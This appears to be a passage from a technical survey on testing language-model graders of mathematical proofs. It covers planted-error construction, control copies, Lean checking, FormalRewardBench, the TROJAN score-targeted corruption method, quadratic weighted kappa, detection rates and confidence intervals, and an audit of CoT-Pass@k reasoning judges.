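- Does the edit look like a typo, or is it merely cosmetic, like renaming a summation index?

A fixed rule used the answers to decide whether to keep or reject the edit. One member of the team then checked 40 of the surviving edits, ten of each type, and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Nine of the ten broken-reasoning edits were judged valid. The bad cases included a malformed number, 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶, which appeared because the program had replaced only part of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Others were claims that the paper neither supported nor clearly contradicted.

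The best reviewing system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. In an audit of 40 edits, 17.5% were doubtful. If that rate held for all the edits and the system flagged none of the doubtful ones, it caught about 87% of the real errors. If it flagged all of the doubtful ones, it caught only about 66%, but this is unlikely because a detection counted only when the reviewer's explanation matched the planted error. The audit was too small for a precise correction, but label noise could plausibly move the result by several points.

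For edits to formulas, the filter confirms an error by finding that the new value disagrees with the same quantity elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer can catch the error by the same comparison, without redoing the mathematics. The filter would probably reject an edit that the tester made consistently throughout the paper, since no disagreement would remain. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write and filter the errors may share biases with the reviewers under test. This concern applies even more to TROJAN's loop, in which one model both writes and criticises each flaw.

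A human expert is a more independent check, but less so when the expert is told what the error is. In the audit of 40 edits, the auditor could see the generator's explanation of why each edit was wrong, and a reader who knows where to look and what to find is likely to agree. In *FormalRx* (2026), the experts also know what kind of error to look for. They see a correct formal statement and a model's altered version, and judge whether the model introduced the intended type of error.

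In a blind check, the expert receives altered and untouched proofs in random order, without being told which are which, and names the first wrong step in each. If the expert names the altered step, the planted flaw is real and is the proof's first error. If the expert finds nothing, the edit may be harmless or just hard to spot, so the tester can reveal it and ask again. The blind check also shows whether the seed proofs have errors of their own.

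In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared model-written proofs with human ones and flagged 29 as containing errors. Experts confirmed 26 of these but found the other three correct. The judge had flagged those three for omitting the cube case, which appears in the longer proof by Heath that it compared them with. A tester who deletes a case from a long seed proof and labels the result flawed can make the same mistake, because the original may include a case that the proof doesn't need.

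### Controls

The simplest control is an untouched copy of each seed proof. It shows how often the grader rejects correct work, which exposes a grader that gets a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything. The control is useful only if the seed proof is correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes 38 proofs from a theorem prover, so they are correct by construction, and injects random errors into some of them. It also includes model-written proofs that contain the models' own errors, but these are harder to label because some break the task's rules while being "arguably correct in spirit".

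The tester needs harmlessly reworded copies, because untouched copies can't show whether a grader reacts to the mathematics or to the editing itself. Ideally, the same editor makes the harmless change in the same place as the planted error. In the divisor proof, the editor could rewrite m/2 + 1 as (m + 2)/2. If the grader rejects this copy too, its rejection of the broken one is little evidence that it noticed the error.

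Control copies need checking too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made both kinds of change to test models that translate prose proofs into Lean. They compared all 2,637 small edits with the originals character by character and confirmed that each edit changed exactly one stretch of text. They also had two models paraphrase whole problems and proofs. An automatic check found that 96.4% of the 2,976 paraphrases kept every number and symbol, and that the rest differed only in formatting. They then read 100 pairs themselves and found no change in meaning.

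### Letting Lean decide

Translating the altered proof into Lean and running the checker can't reliably replace this work, because both acceptance and rejection can be misleading.

If Lean accepts the translation of a flawed proof, the translator may have silently repaired the flaw before Lean checked it. Gui and colleagues measured how often this happens by changing a number or symbol inside a proof. On average, five of their seven models kept the change in only 6.3% of the cases where the judge could tell, and restored the original in the rest. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems designed for translating proofs, kept it in 41.8% and 26.1% of cases. In one problem the edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², and ProofBridge wrote 2². When the team deleted the justification of a step from problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-level problems, the models supplied their own in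 57% to 86% of identifiable cases.

A proof may be sound even if Lean rejects its translation. *LeanPRM* had Claude Opus 5 read 100 of its proofs without seeing the labels derived from Lean, and 99 of the answers were usable. Claude disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A closer audit showed that many failures were in the formal code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or an automatic tactic that could not finish. The judge considered the prose steps behind these failures sound in 77% to 93% of cases, so the team removed those proofs. The team kept the two largest classes of mathematical error, though the judge still considered 13 of 30 steps in them sound.

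*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its method rewrites a proof before checking it, which can create gaps, so it compares every reported error with the original text. It dismisses an error only if it can quote a passage from the original that correctly supplies the missing reasoning.

### FormalRewardBench

Translation is unnecessary if the proofs are in Lean from the start. *FormalRewardBench* does this to compare reward models, which score proofs during training. Lean itself only accepts or rejects, whereas a reward model could give partial credit. The benchmark consists of 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem, 50 pairs for each of five ways of producing the incorrect one. The problems come from miniF2F and the correct proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that specialises in Lean. Claude Opus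 4.5 did the rest of the writing:

- **Minimal change:** it altered one detail of a correct proof, such as a lemma name or the choice between two similar hypotheses.
- **Misleading comments:** it took a proof that a specialised prover had got wrong and added comments explaining the steps as if they were right.
- **Python code:** it wrote a Python program to solve the problem instead of a Lean proof.
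- **Forced mistakes:** it wrote an incorrect proof with errors typical of language models, such as an incomplete case analysis.
- **Verbose proofs:** it wrote a long, elaborate proof with many intermediate lemmas.

The prompt for verbose proofs tells the model to write long, sophisticated proofs but doesn't tell it to include errors. The flaws in these proofs are therefore the model's own mistakes, which Lean then identified.

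For each problem and method, the model wrote three candidates. Each had to be valid Lean syntax, and Lean's type checker (the component that accepts or rejects a proof) had to reject it for a more than superficial reason, such as a "type mismatch" rather than an "unexpected token". The Python programs skipped the Lean filters because they aren't Lean. The team also read 50 pairs, ten per method. So for four of the five methods, the type checker confirms that the correct proof is complete and that the incorrect one fails. A Python program is labeled incorrect only because the answer must be in Lean, even though the program may compute the right result.

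The team scored models in two ways. In the pointwise test, the model marked each proof separately and had to give the correct one the higher mark, so a tie counted as a failure. In the pairwise test, the model saw both proofs together, once in each order, and had to choose the correct one both times. Guessing at random, independently each time, would pass the pairwise test 25% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both tests, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise. GPT-5.2 scored 48.9% and 39.7%. Among models trained to judge text, Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored highest on the pointwise test (52.8%) and Selene-1-70B on the pairwise test (44.4%). Models built to write Lean proofs did worst, scoring at most 36.4% pointwise and 24.4% pairwise. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly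 choosing the first proof.

Pairwise results by method, in percent, show where the scores came from:

| Model | Minimal change | Comments | Python | Forced mistakes | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 8 | 28 | 46 | 18 | 22 |

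The judging models did best on the Python pairs, where they only had to notice the wrong language. Without those pairs, Selene's average falls from 44.4% to 31.5% and CompassJudger's from 35.2% to 19.0%. An overall score can therefore depend heavily on the one category that Lean did not certify. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the planted errors and may recognise its own kind of mistake more easily, so its lead may also be inflated.

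### Wrong or only under-justified

An error that Lean detects in a formal proof may not be an error in prose. *FormalRewardBench* illustrates its minimal change with a proof that a < c follows from a < b and b < c. The altered version passes the two assumptions to the lemma in the wrong order, so Lean reports an error, but a prose proof can cite the two inequalities in either order. The paper's example of a verbose proof derives n + 0 = 0 + n and 0 + n = n, then calls the wrong tactic to finish. A human reader would accept the prose version because the conclusion is immediate.

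A step in a Lean proof either passes the checker or fails, but a step in a prose proof can be true and still lack sufficient justification. How much justification is sufficient depends on the reader. *LeanPRM* labels such a step incorrect, whereas ProcessBench, a benchmark of short worked solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

An example from *LeanPRM* shows how hard it is to tell whether a step is flawed. The problem is to show that among any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a fourth power. The nine primes below 26 give 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. One long step of the proof is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs. As long as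 more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so the proof sets them aside and repeats the argument. This gives the claimed count, because removing one pair leaves n − 2 numbers, and (n − 2 − 512)/2 + 1 equals (n − 512)/2.

The Lean version of this step failed, and *LeanPRM* labels the step an unjustified assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only at the next step, where the proof begins to count the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. That next step has a gap because two pairs can share a root. For example, 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The gap is easy to close, because the four numbers in two such pairs already multiply to a fourth power. All four models were wrong according to the official label, but the later objection may be more accurate than the label.

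Graders also make the opposite mistake. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions that their own grader had marked very differently from the experts. When a proof relied on a false general claim, the grader often treated the claim as merely lacking justification and gave partial credit, even though the error invalidated the whole method.

If the planted error is a false claim, the tester can confirm it with a counterexample, such as m = 1 for the bound d(m) ≤ m/2. Omissions have no counterexample, so the tester and the grader need the same rule about which steps a proof must contain. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges in advance which omissions were acceptable and let them mark a verdict as uncertain. The judges did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. A tester could use the same option to set aside doubtful corruptions, but discarding them all would remove the borderline cases, where a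 grader's standards matter most.

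## Planting errors that cost a chosen number of marks

To test a grader that marks proofs from 0 to 7, testers need flawed proofs whose correct marks they know. Ospanov and colleagues make such proofs by choosing a mark and then planting errors to match it.

### Working backwards from a mark

Ospanov and colleagues call the method backward construction. They take a correct reference solution and work out which part earns each mark in the marking scheme. Then they draw a target mark at random and damage enough of those parts to bring the total down to that target.

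The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (for large odd n, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed d) shows how this works. The reference solution takes n > 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) and numbers the digits from the right, starting at 0. Digit i is

aᵢ = ⌊(nᵏ⁻ⁱ mod 2ⁱ⁺¹n) / 2ⁱ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The remainder inside is a multiple of n, because n divides both nᵏ⁻ⁱ and 2ⁱ⁺¹n. It isn't zero, because nᵏ⁻ⁱ is odd. It is therefore at least n, and n/2ⁱ is greater than d + 1 for every i up to k − 1, so digits 0 to k − 1 all exceed d. There are no further digits, because nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ.

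The scheme gives one mark for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in the form above, two for the bound and one for finishing. A solution earns the finishing mark only if it proves that nᵏ has at most k digits. To make a solution worth 6 marks, the tester deletes the remark that nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ and changes nothing else.

Most readers would fill in that remark without noticing it was missing, and the altered solution still passes under the convention that counts scores of 6 and 7 as correct. A grader can be sure that the omission loses a mark only by checking the marking scheme. In the Blind setting, a grader has neither the scheme nor a reference solution, and so has to find the flaw and guess such conventions.

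The conventions aren't official either. The olympiad publishes no marking schemes, so *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which graded models on the same six problems, used its own, written with help from solutions on a problem-solving forum. Ospanov and colleagues took marking schemes and reference solutions from MathArena, a public collection of competition problems and gradings.

In the sixth problem, about sharing cupcakes, the reference proof starts by defining a graph that later steps use. A proof with an error planted in that definition therefore loses marks on the later lines too, even where their wording hasn't changed.

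### The hand-made set

The 48 hand-made solutions, eight per problem on average, form a set named Trojan-Bench(H). Two experts marked each solution independently, referring to the marking scheme and the reference solution, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one mark. The label is this agreed mark rather than the target mark. This guards against mislabelling, since a solution gets a higher mark if the edit does less damage than intended.

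The paper's count of error types has 77 entries:

| Error type | Count |
|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 |
| Conceptual error, such as a wrong construction | 12 |
| Computational slip | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 6 |
| None | 6 |

The 48 solutions contain 71 errors, so many of them have more than one, and a low mark doesn't show which error the grader noticed. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often because they are easy to control and to "spot right away". The set may therefore lean towards errors that people find obvious.

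The test also uses only six problems. Solutions to the same problem share most of their text, so a grader that misunderstands the cupcake problem will probably mismark several solutions at once. The 48 marks therefore carry less information than marks on 48 different problems would.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%. The study's main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

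*DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for data-science agents, sets out the standard calculation. One table counts how often each pair of marks occurs, and another holds the counts to expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A third gives each pair a weight proportional to the square of the difference between its marks. Kappa is 1 minus the weighted sum of the observed counts divided by the weighted sum of the expected counts. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, call the usual definition cumbersome and derive a simpler equivalent. One way to write it without tables is

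κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between two marks for the same proof) / (mean squared difference between marks for randomly paired proofs).

Identical marks give 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on essay marking, uses the conventional labels of "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, "substantial" for 0.6 to 0.8 and "almost perfect" above 0.8.

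It also warns that kappa depends on how the marks are distributed. Suppose a grader gives every proof one mark too many. If the true marks are 0, 2, 4 and 6, kappa is 0.91. If they are 3, 4, 5 and 6, kappa is 0.71, because randomly paired marks are closer together.

Kappa also combines whether a grader detects an error with how severely it judges that error. Suppose a grader finds the fatal flaw in a proof that deserves 2, but thinks it minor and gives 5. The squared difference is 9. If the grader misses the flaw in a proof that deserves 6 and gives 7, the squared difference is only 1, so the missed flaw counts less against the grader than the detected one. None of the study's seven measures is a detection rate, and none checks whether the grader named the planted error.

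Ospanov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.89 between the two experts. These figures are hard to reconcile, because kappa equals the correlation when two markers have the same average and spread of marks. The experts' averages differed by only 0.08, so the gap would mean that one expert's marks were spread almost twice as widely as the other's. Another possible explanation is a mistake in the weighting. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, seven pairs of ratings gave a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. If the 0.76 came from linear weights, the experts' quadratic kappa would be close to 0.89, and the graders would be further behind people than the study suggests.

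### The automatic loop

TROJAN automates the construction from a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a score profile, which sets the marks the flawed solution should earn on each line of the scheme. The profile for the 6-mark solution above is 1 of 1, 3 of 3, 2 of 2 and 0 of 1. The total alone would not specify where the error should go.

Claude Opus 4.6 does all the writing, in three stages:

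1. **Generation.** The model reads one worked example, the 6-mark solution, and writes a flawed solution to the new problem. It may copy the reference wherever the profile gives full marks. Elsewhere the error has to match the loss. For one mark out of three, the prompt suggests an unchecked edge case or an index that is off by one. For all three, it suggests a missing argument or a theorem whose conditions fail. Every error must be one that a competent but imperfect student could make.
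2. **Critique.** The same model, with a different prompt, marks each line of the scheme and compares the result with the profile. If the solution deserves too many marks, the model proposes a bigger but believable mistake. If it deserves too few, the model proposes what to restore.
3. **Revision.** The model changes the lines that missed their targets and leaves the others as they are.

Critique and revision repeat until the solution passes several critiques in a row or reaches the maximum number of rounds. One weakness is that the critique prompt includes the target marks, and a marker who has been told the intended mark is more likely to find reasons for it.

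The team chose the cap on rounds and the number of acceptances in a row by trying 13 combinations. Experts marked ten outputs from each combination, and the team compared those marks with the targets. A cap of five rounds with two acceptances gave the best kappa, 0.884. A cap of three rounds with two acceptances gave 0.833.

Ten outputs are too few to support that choice. The reported errors imply that the squared differences for the ten proofs add up to 5 with the winning settings and 8 with the runner-up. One proof being two marks off instead of one would account for the gap. *Beyond Training* found the same sensitivity in its seven pairs of ratings, where changing a single rating moved the weighted kappa by about 0.13. The winning settings may be good, but the test couldn't distinguish them from similar ones.

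With these settings the loop produced Trojan-Bench(S), a set of 200 solutions to problems from four competitions: the 2025 and 2026 USA olympiads, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2025 International Mathematics Competition. The labels are the target marks, so a solution that missed its target is mislabeled.

To estimate how often that happens, two experts marked a sample of 50. Their marks were within one of the target in 83% of cases, within two in 90%, and at least three away in the remaining 10%. The experts never differed from each other by more than one mark, so differences in their judgment can't explain those gaps. If the rate holds for the whole set, about 20 of the 200 labels are off by at least three marks.

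### What the graders scored

Each grader marked every proof 16 times, and its most common mark was used. The table gives kappa for eight of the 20 graders. Those with a reasoning mode used it.

| Grader | Hand-made, Full | Hand-made, Blind | Machine-made, Full | Machine-made, Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 | not run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
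| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

No grader reached 0.70 on the hand-made set. Ospanov and colleagues take this minimum from a guideline on automated scoring in education, and note that it isn't a universal standard. The highest value for an ordinary grader was 0.69, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached when its 16 marks were averaged instead of taking the most common one. GPT-5 Mini had the highest value in the Blind setting, 0.53. The newest graders date from spring 2026, so later models may do better.

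In the Full setting, GPT-5's marks had a root mean squared error of 2.01, only slightly better than giving every proof the average mark. That would produce an error of about 2.2, the standard deviation of the experts' marks implied by the published statistics.

Much of the error came from graders being too generous. Fourteen graders marked the hand-made set both with and without the scheme and the reference solution. On average, they gave 1.48 marks too many with them and 0.51 too few without them. One passage in the paper's appendix reverses the meaning of positive and negative bias and concludes that the scheme makes graders stricter, but the paper's definition of bias, its tables and its worked cases all point to generosity.

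Gemini 3 Pro gave about 2.6 marks too many to solutions that deserved 0, but marked perfect ones correctly. This surplus doesn't cancel out in GRPO training, as a constant one would, because it narrows the gap between bad proofs and good ones.

A marking scheme can mislead a grader. In the Blind setting, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 over 16 attempts to a cupcake problem solution that the experts had given 0, and it listed six major faults, including a misunderstanding of the graph. In the Full setting it gave 7 every time and called the same graph "a viable reformulation". The scheme lists the parts of a correct proof, such as the use of Hall's theorem (a condition for matching each person with a different item). A wrong proof that mentions the theorem in the right place looks like a match, and a grader that follows the scheme line by line may not check whether an earlier error invalidates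 the later step.

Ospanov and colleagues say that small models do this and larger ones don't, but Gemini 3 Pro did much the same in one of their own cases. Its most common mark for a cupcake solution worth 0 was 6. It gave no marks for the graph but full marks for two later steps that depended on it.

In another case, Gemini 3 Pro noticed an off-by-one index in a solution that should have scored 5, called it a transcription slip, corrected it and gave 7 in all 16 attempts. Repeated marking can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark all 16 times on 38 of the 48 solutions.

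The study's remedy, MABGrader, makes the model consider low marks. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes the best case for that mark. It then rates the cases under a separate prompt, and a bandit algorithm (a rule for dividing a limited number of trials among options) decides which ones to rate again. Ties go to the lower mark. On the hand-made set in the Full setting, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely improved, to 0.66. Qwen3.5-27B also went from 1.81 marks too generous to 0.98 marks too strict. The team tuned the algorithm on the same 48 solutions, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

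### Hand-made and machine-made errors compared

Ospanov and colleagues compared the hand-made solutions with 48 machine-made solutions to the same six problems. On average, kappa was 0.07 lower and root mean squared error 0.12 higher on the hand-made solutions, so the hand-made errors were harder to mark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, did worse on the machine-made solutions.

The advantage of machine-made errors seems to come largely from the scheme. In the table, which covers all 200 machine-made solutions, GPT-5 does better on them in the Full setting (0.67 against 0.62) but not in the Blind setting (0.46 against 0.47). This fits the way TROJAN aims each error at particular lines of the scheme, so that a grader that goes through those lines can often recover the target mark.

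The graders' results on the two sets had a correlation of 0.89, which Ospanov and colleagues take as a sign that the machine-made set is a good stand-in for the hand-made one. That inference is reasonable, but the correlation can't support anything broader, because people or models planted every error in both sets, starting from the same kind of reference solution and the same schemes. Graders could rank quite differently on errors that arise spontaneously or errors that a policy finds.

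### Training graders on planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues also used the machine-made solutions as training data. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, to give the target marks, with examples from both settings, and ran them without a reasoning phase. These are the results on the 2025 USA olympiad problems:

| Model | Setting | Kappa before → after | Root mean squared error before → after | Average surplus before → after |
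|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | Full | 0.02 → 0.35 | 4.00 → 2.08 | 3.23 → 0.27 |
| 27B | Full | 0.36 → 0.47 | 2.98 → 2.10 | 1.54 → 0.77 |
| 9B | Blind | 0.06 → 0.07 | 2.52 → 2.40 | 0.63 → 0.39 |
| 27B | Blind | −0.11 → 0.06 | 4.12 → 2.50 | −3.40 → 0.21 |

Most of the improvement was in the average mark. Before training, the 9B model in the Full setting gave far too many marks, and the 27B model in the Blind setting gave far too few. Training brought both close to the experts' average, but it did much less to help the models tell good proofs from bad ones. In the Blind setting, kappa stayed near zero, and both models still had larger errors than the roughly 2.2 they would get by giving every proof the average mark.

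The gains in the Full setting also come partly from familiarity, because the training data included other flawed solutions to the same six problems. When the team retrained the 9B model without those solutions, its kappa in the Full setting was 0.23 instead of 0.35, so about a third of the gain disappeared. They report no such test for the 27B model, but they report gains on the model-written proofs in ProofBench, which are relevant to whether planted errors resemble the errors models make.

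The choice of model that plants the errors may matter less than Ospanov and colleagues suggest. They replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and state that they left out the six test problems for this comparison. They present Opus as the better source in the Full setting, where the 9B model reached a kappa of 0.35 with errors from Opus and 0.23 with errors from DeepSeek. But the 0.35 comes from a run that included the six problems. Without those problems, training on errors from Opus also gives 0.23.

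## Measuring how many planted errors a grader catches

After confirming the flaws, the tester sends the grader every original proof and every corrupted copy, in random order and in separate requests, and counts the verdicts. These counts show whether the grader notices errors at all, whereas TROJAN's agreement scores combine this with how many marks the grader deducts.

### Rates and pairs

The detection rate is the share of corrupted copies that the grader rejects, and the miss rate is the share that it accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of originals that it rejects. If the grader gives marks, the tester must choose a pass mark, such as the 6 out of 7 that Mahdavi and colleagues use. A higher pass mark tends to raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

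A grader that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so the tester needs a number that takes both kinds of mistake into account. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate D and the share of originals accepted, 1 − F, where F is the false alarm rate:

balanced accuracy = (D + 1 − F) / 2.

Rejecting everything, accepting everything and tossing a coin all score 50%. Suppose two graders each read 200 originals and their 200 corrupted copies:

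| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies rejected | 170 | 190 |
| Originals rejected | 30 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 85% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 72.5% |

Grader B has a higher detection rate than grader A but is worse at separating correct proofs from flawed ones, which matters in training. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, grader A gives correct proofs an average reward of 0.85 and flawed ones 0.15, while grader B gives them 0.50 and 0.05. The gap is 0.70 for A and 0.45 for B, so A gives the policy a clearer signal. This gap always equals D − F, which is also 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

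Someone who only wants to filter finished proofs might still prefer B. If half of the proofs are correct, 91% of the proofs B accepts are correct, compared with 85% for A.

Each copy is paired with its original, so the tester can also count the pairs in which the grader accepts the original and rejects the copy. Grader A gets between 70% of pairs right, if its mistakes all fall on different pairs, and 85%, if they fall on the same pairs. Grader B gets between 45% and 50%, while a grader that tossed a coin for each proof would average 25%.

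Counting the pairs a grader gets right shows when it is reacting to the problem instead of the proof. Suppose a grader rejects both versions of every geometry proof and accepts both versions of everything else, and half of the proofs are geometry. Its detection rate is 50%, but it gets no pair right. The count is also stricter than the pointwise test in *FormalRewardBench*, which a grader can pass while giving both proofs a high mark, as long as the correct proof's mark is higher.

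### How far to trust a rate

A detection rate from 200 copies is an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed share p̂ in the sense that

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of copies and 1.96 gives roughly 95% confidence. For 170 rejections out of 200, the interval runs from 79.4% to 89.3%. It widens quickly when the tester breaks the results down by error type. If the grader catches 17 of 20 circular arguments, the rate is again 85%, but the interval runs from 64% to 95%.

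A grader can also catch every planted error in a test and still have a nonzero miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all n copies with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a grader with no misses in 200 copies could still have a miss rate of about 1.5%.

Even a miss rate this small can lead to many rewarded errors in a training run. One pass through QED-Nano's roughly 5,000 problems, with 16 proofs for each, produces about 80,000 proofs. If half were flawed and the grader missed 1.5% of those, it would accept about 600 flawed proofs. To rule out a miss rate above one in 10,000, the tester would need to see no misses in about 30,000 copies.

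These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the tester makes ten copies from each of 20 seed proofs, copies of the same proof are related, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The same is true of Ospanov and colleagues' 48 solutions to six problems. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over seed proofs. The tester repeatedly draws 20 seed proofs at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate from all their copies each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

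### An audit of judges that check reasoning

Pass@k is the estimated probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the correct final answer. This includes lucky guesses, so researchers proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if a language-model judge also approves its reasoning. In September 2026 Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning. They used the CoT-Pass@k prompt, which tells the judge to put strong emphasis on the reasoning and to list any errors, even if the final answer is correct.

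Each of the 720 solutions came in five variants: the untouched original and one copy for each of the team's four rule-based edits. Three judges read all 3,600 variants three times each. They were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and R1-distill, the eight-billion-parameter model that the metric's designers had used. A judge accepted a variant if it approved it more often than it rejected it. The table gives the percentage of variants accepted:

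| Variant | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| One number changed in the reasoning | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Wrong final answer only | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Wrong answer throughout the solution | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

All three judges did no better than chance at detecting the changed number, with balanced accuracies of 49% to 50%. Qwen3.6, for example, rejected 1.8% of the altered solutions and 2.2% of the untouched ones.

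To check whether small differences like these could be chance, Taşaltı and colleagues used McNemar's test for paired data, which counts only the verdicts that flipped and the direction of each flip. If the edit had no effect, flips from accept to reject would be as likely as flips from reject to accept, so the calculation is the same as for a fair coin. For the changed number, the p-values were 1 for V4-Flash, 0.55 for Qwen3.6 and 0.23 for R1-distill, which is no evidence of an effect.

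A high p-value can also mean that a test was too small to find an effect. The team therefore bootstrapped the difference in acceptance, which was at most 1.5 points in either direction for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and at most 5 for R1-distill. These limits are probably too narrow, because 432 of the 720 solutions answer the same 30 problems from an American competition in English, Turkish or Portuguese. But the acceptance rate for solutions with the changed number stayed within four points of the rate for untouched solutions on each of the five problem sets.

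The judges reacted much more to the final answer. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, but rejected fewer when the same wrong value ran through the whole solution (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). The second edit does more damage to the mathematics, so a judge that checked the steps should have been at least as strict with it. The team concludes that these two judges mostly check whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. R1-distill instead accepted fewer of the consistently wrong solutions, but it accepted most wrong answers of either kind.

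This result is worrying for proof graders because many proofs have no final answer, so a grader that relies on a mismatch at the end would have no mismatch to find. However, the rates may not carry over to finished proofs. The solutions were long transcripts of models thinking, with a median length of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) on four of the five problem sets. A reader could reasonably treat one wrong number in such a transcript as a slip, and the team did not check by hand whether later steps used the number. The same edit would be a more serious fault in a finished proof, where each line is supposed to be correct.

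The errors the judges missed also affected the metric. Across four sets of competition problems, requiring the judge's approval lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models but only 4.1 points for a newer one. The judges approved nearly all of the newer models' correct answers. These models may reason better, but approval from judges that miss errors in the reasoning isn't good evidence of that.

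### Asking more than once

A grader can return different verdicts on the same proof because language models usually sample their output at random. Suppose a grader has a 20% chance of approving a flawed copy on each independent attempt. If the majority of three verdicts decides, the grader approves the copy 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If all three verdicts must be approvals, the probability falls to 0.2³ = 0.8%.

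Repeated grading helps only if the misses are random. A grader that approves the same fifth of the copies every time and always rejects the rest also has a miss rate of 20%, but no voting rule can lower it. A policy can learn to exploit these consistent misses. The tester should therefore report how often the grader approved each copy and the average over all copies.

In the CoT-Pass@k audit, requiring three approvals cut Qwen3.6's acceptance of solutions with only a wrong final answer from 34.3% to 7.8%. It also cut acceptance of untouched solutions from 97.8% to 81.2%, so part of the apparent gain in detection came from a stricter standard. Solutions with a changed number were still accepted 81.0% of the time, almost as often as untouched ones.

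R1-distill was the least stable judge. When it gave three verdicts on an untouched solution, they conflicted 22% of the time, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6. It also gave no verdict in 16.5% of its judgments. The majority rule ignored these missing verdicts, but the rule requiring three approvals counted them as rejections, and R1-distill's acceptance of untouched solutions fell to 36.4%. Counting missing verdicts as rejections can therefore make a grader seem to catch more errors than it does.

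### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

Grader B in the worked example rejects half of the correct proofs, so it probably also rejects some corrupted copies without noticing the planted flaw. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Let d be the share of planted flaws that the grader notices, and suppose it raises unfounded objections to the remaining copies as often as it does to originals. Then

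D = d + (1 − d)F, so d = (D − F)/(1 − F).

This gives 90% for grader B and about 82% for grader A. Under this model, B is better at noticing flaws, but its many false alarms make its verdicts less useful. The estimate depends on the assumption about unfounded objections, so it is safer to ask the grader to name the error and count a rejection only if it names the planted one.

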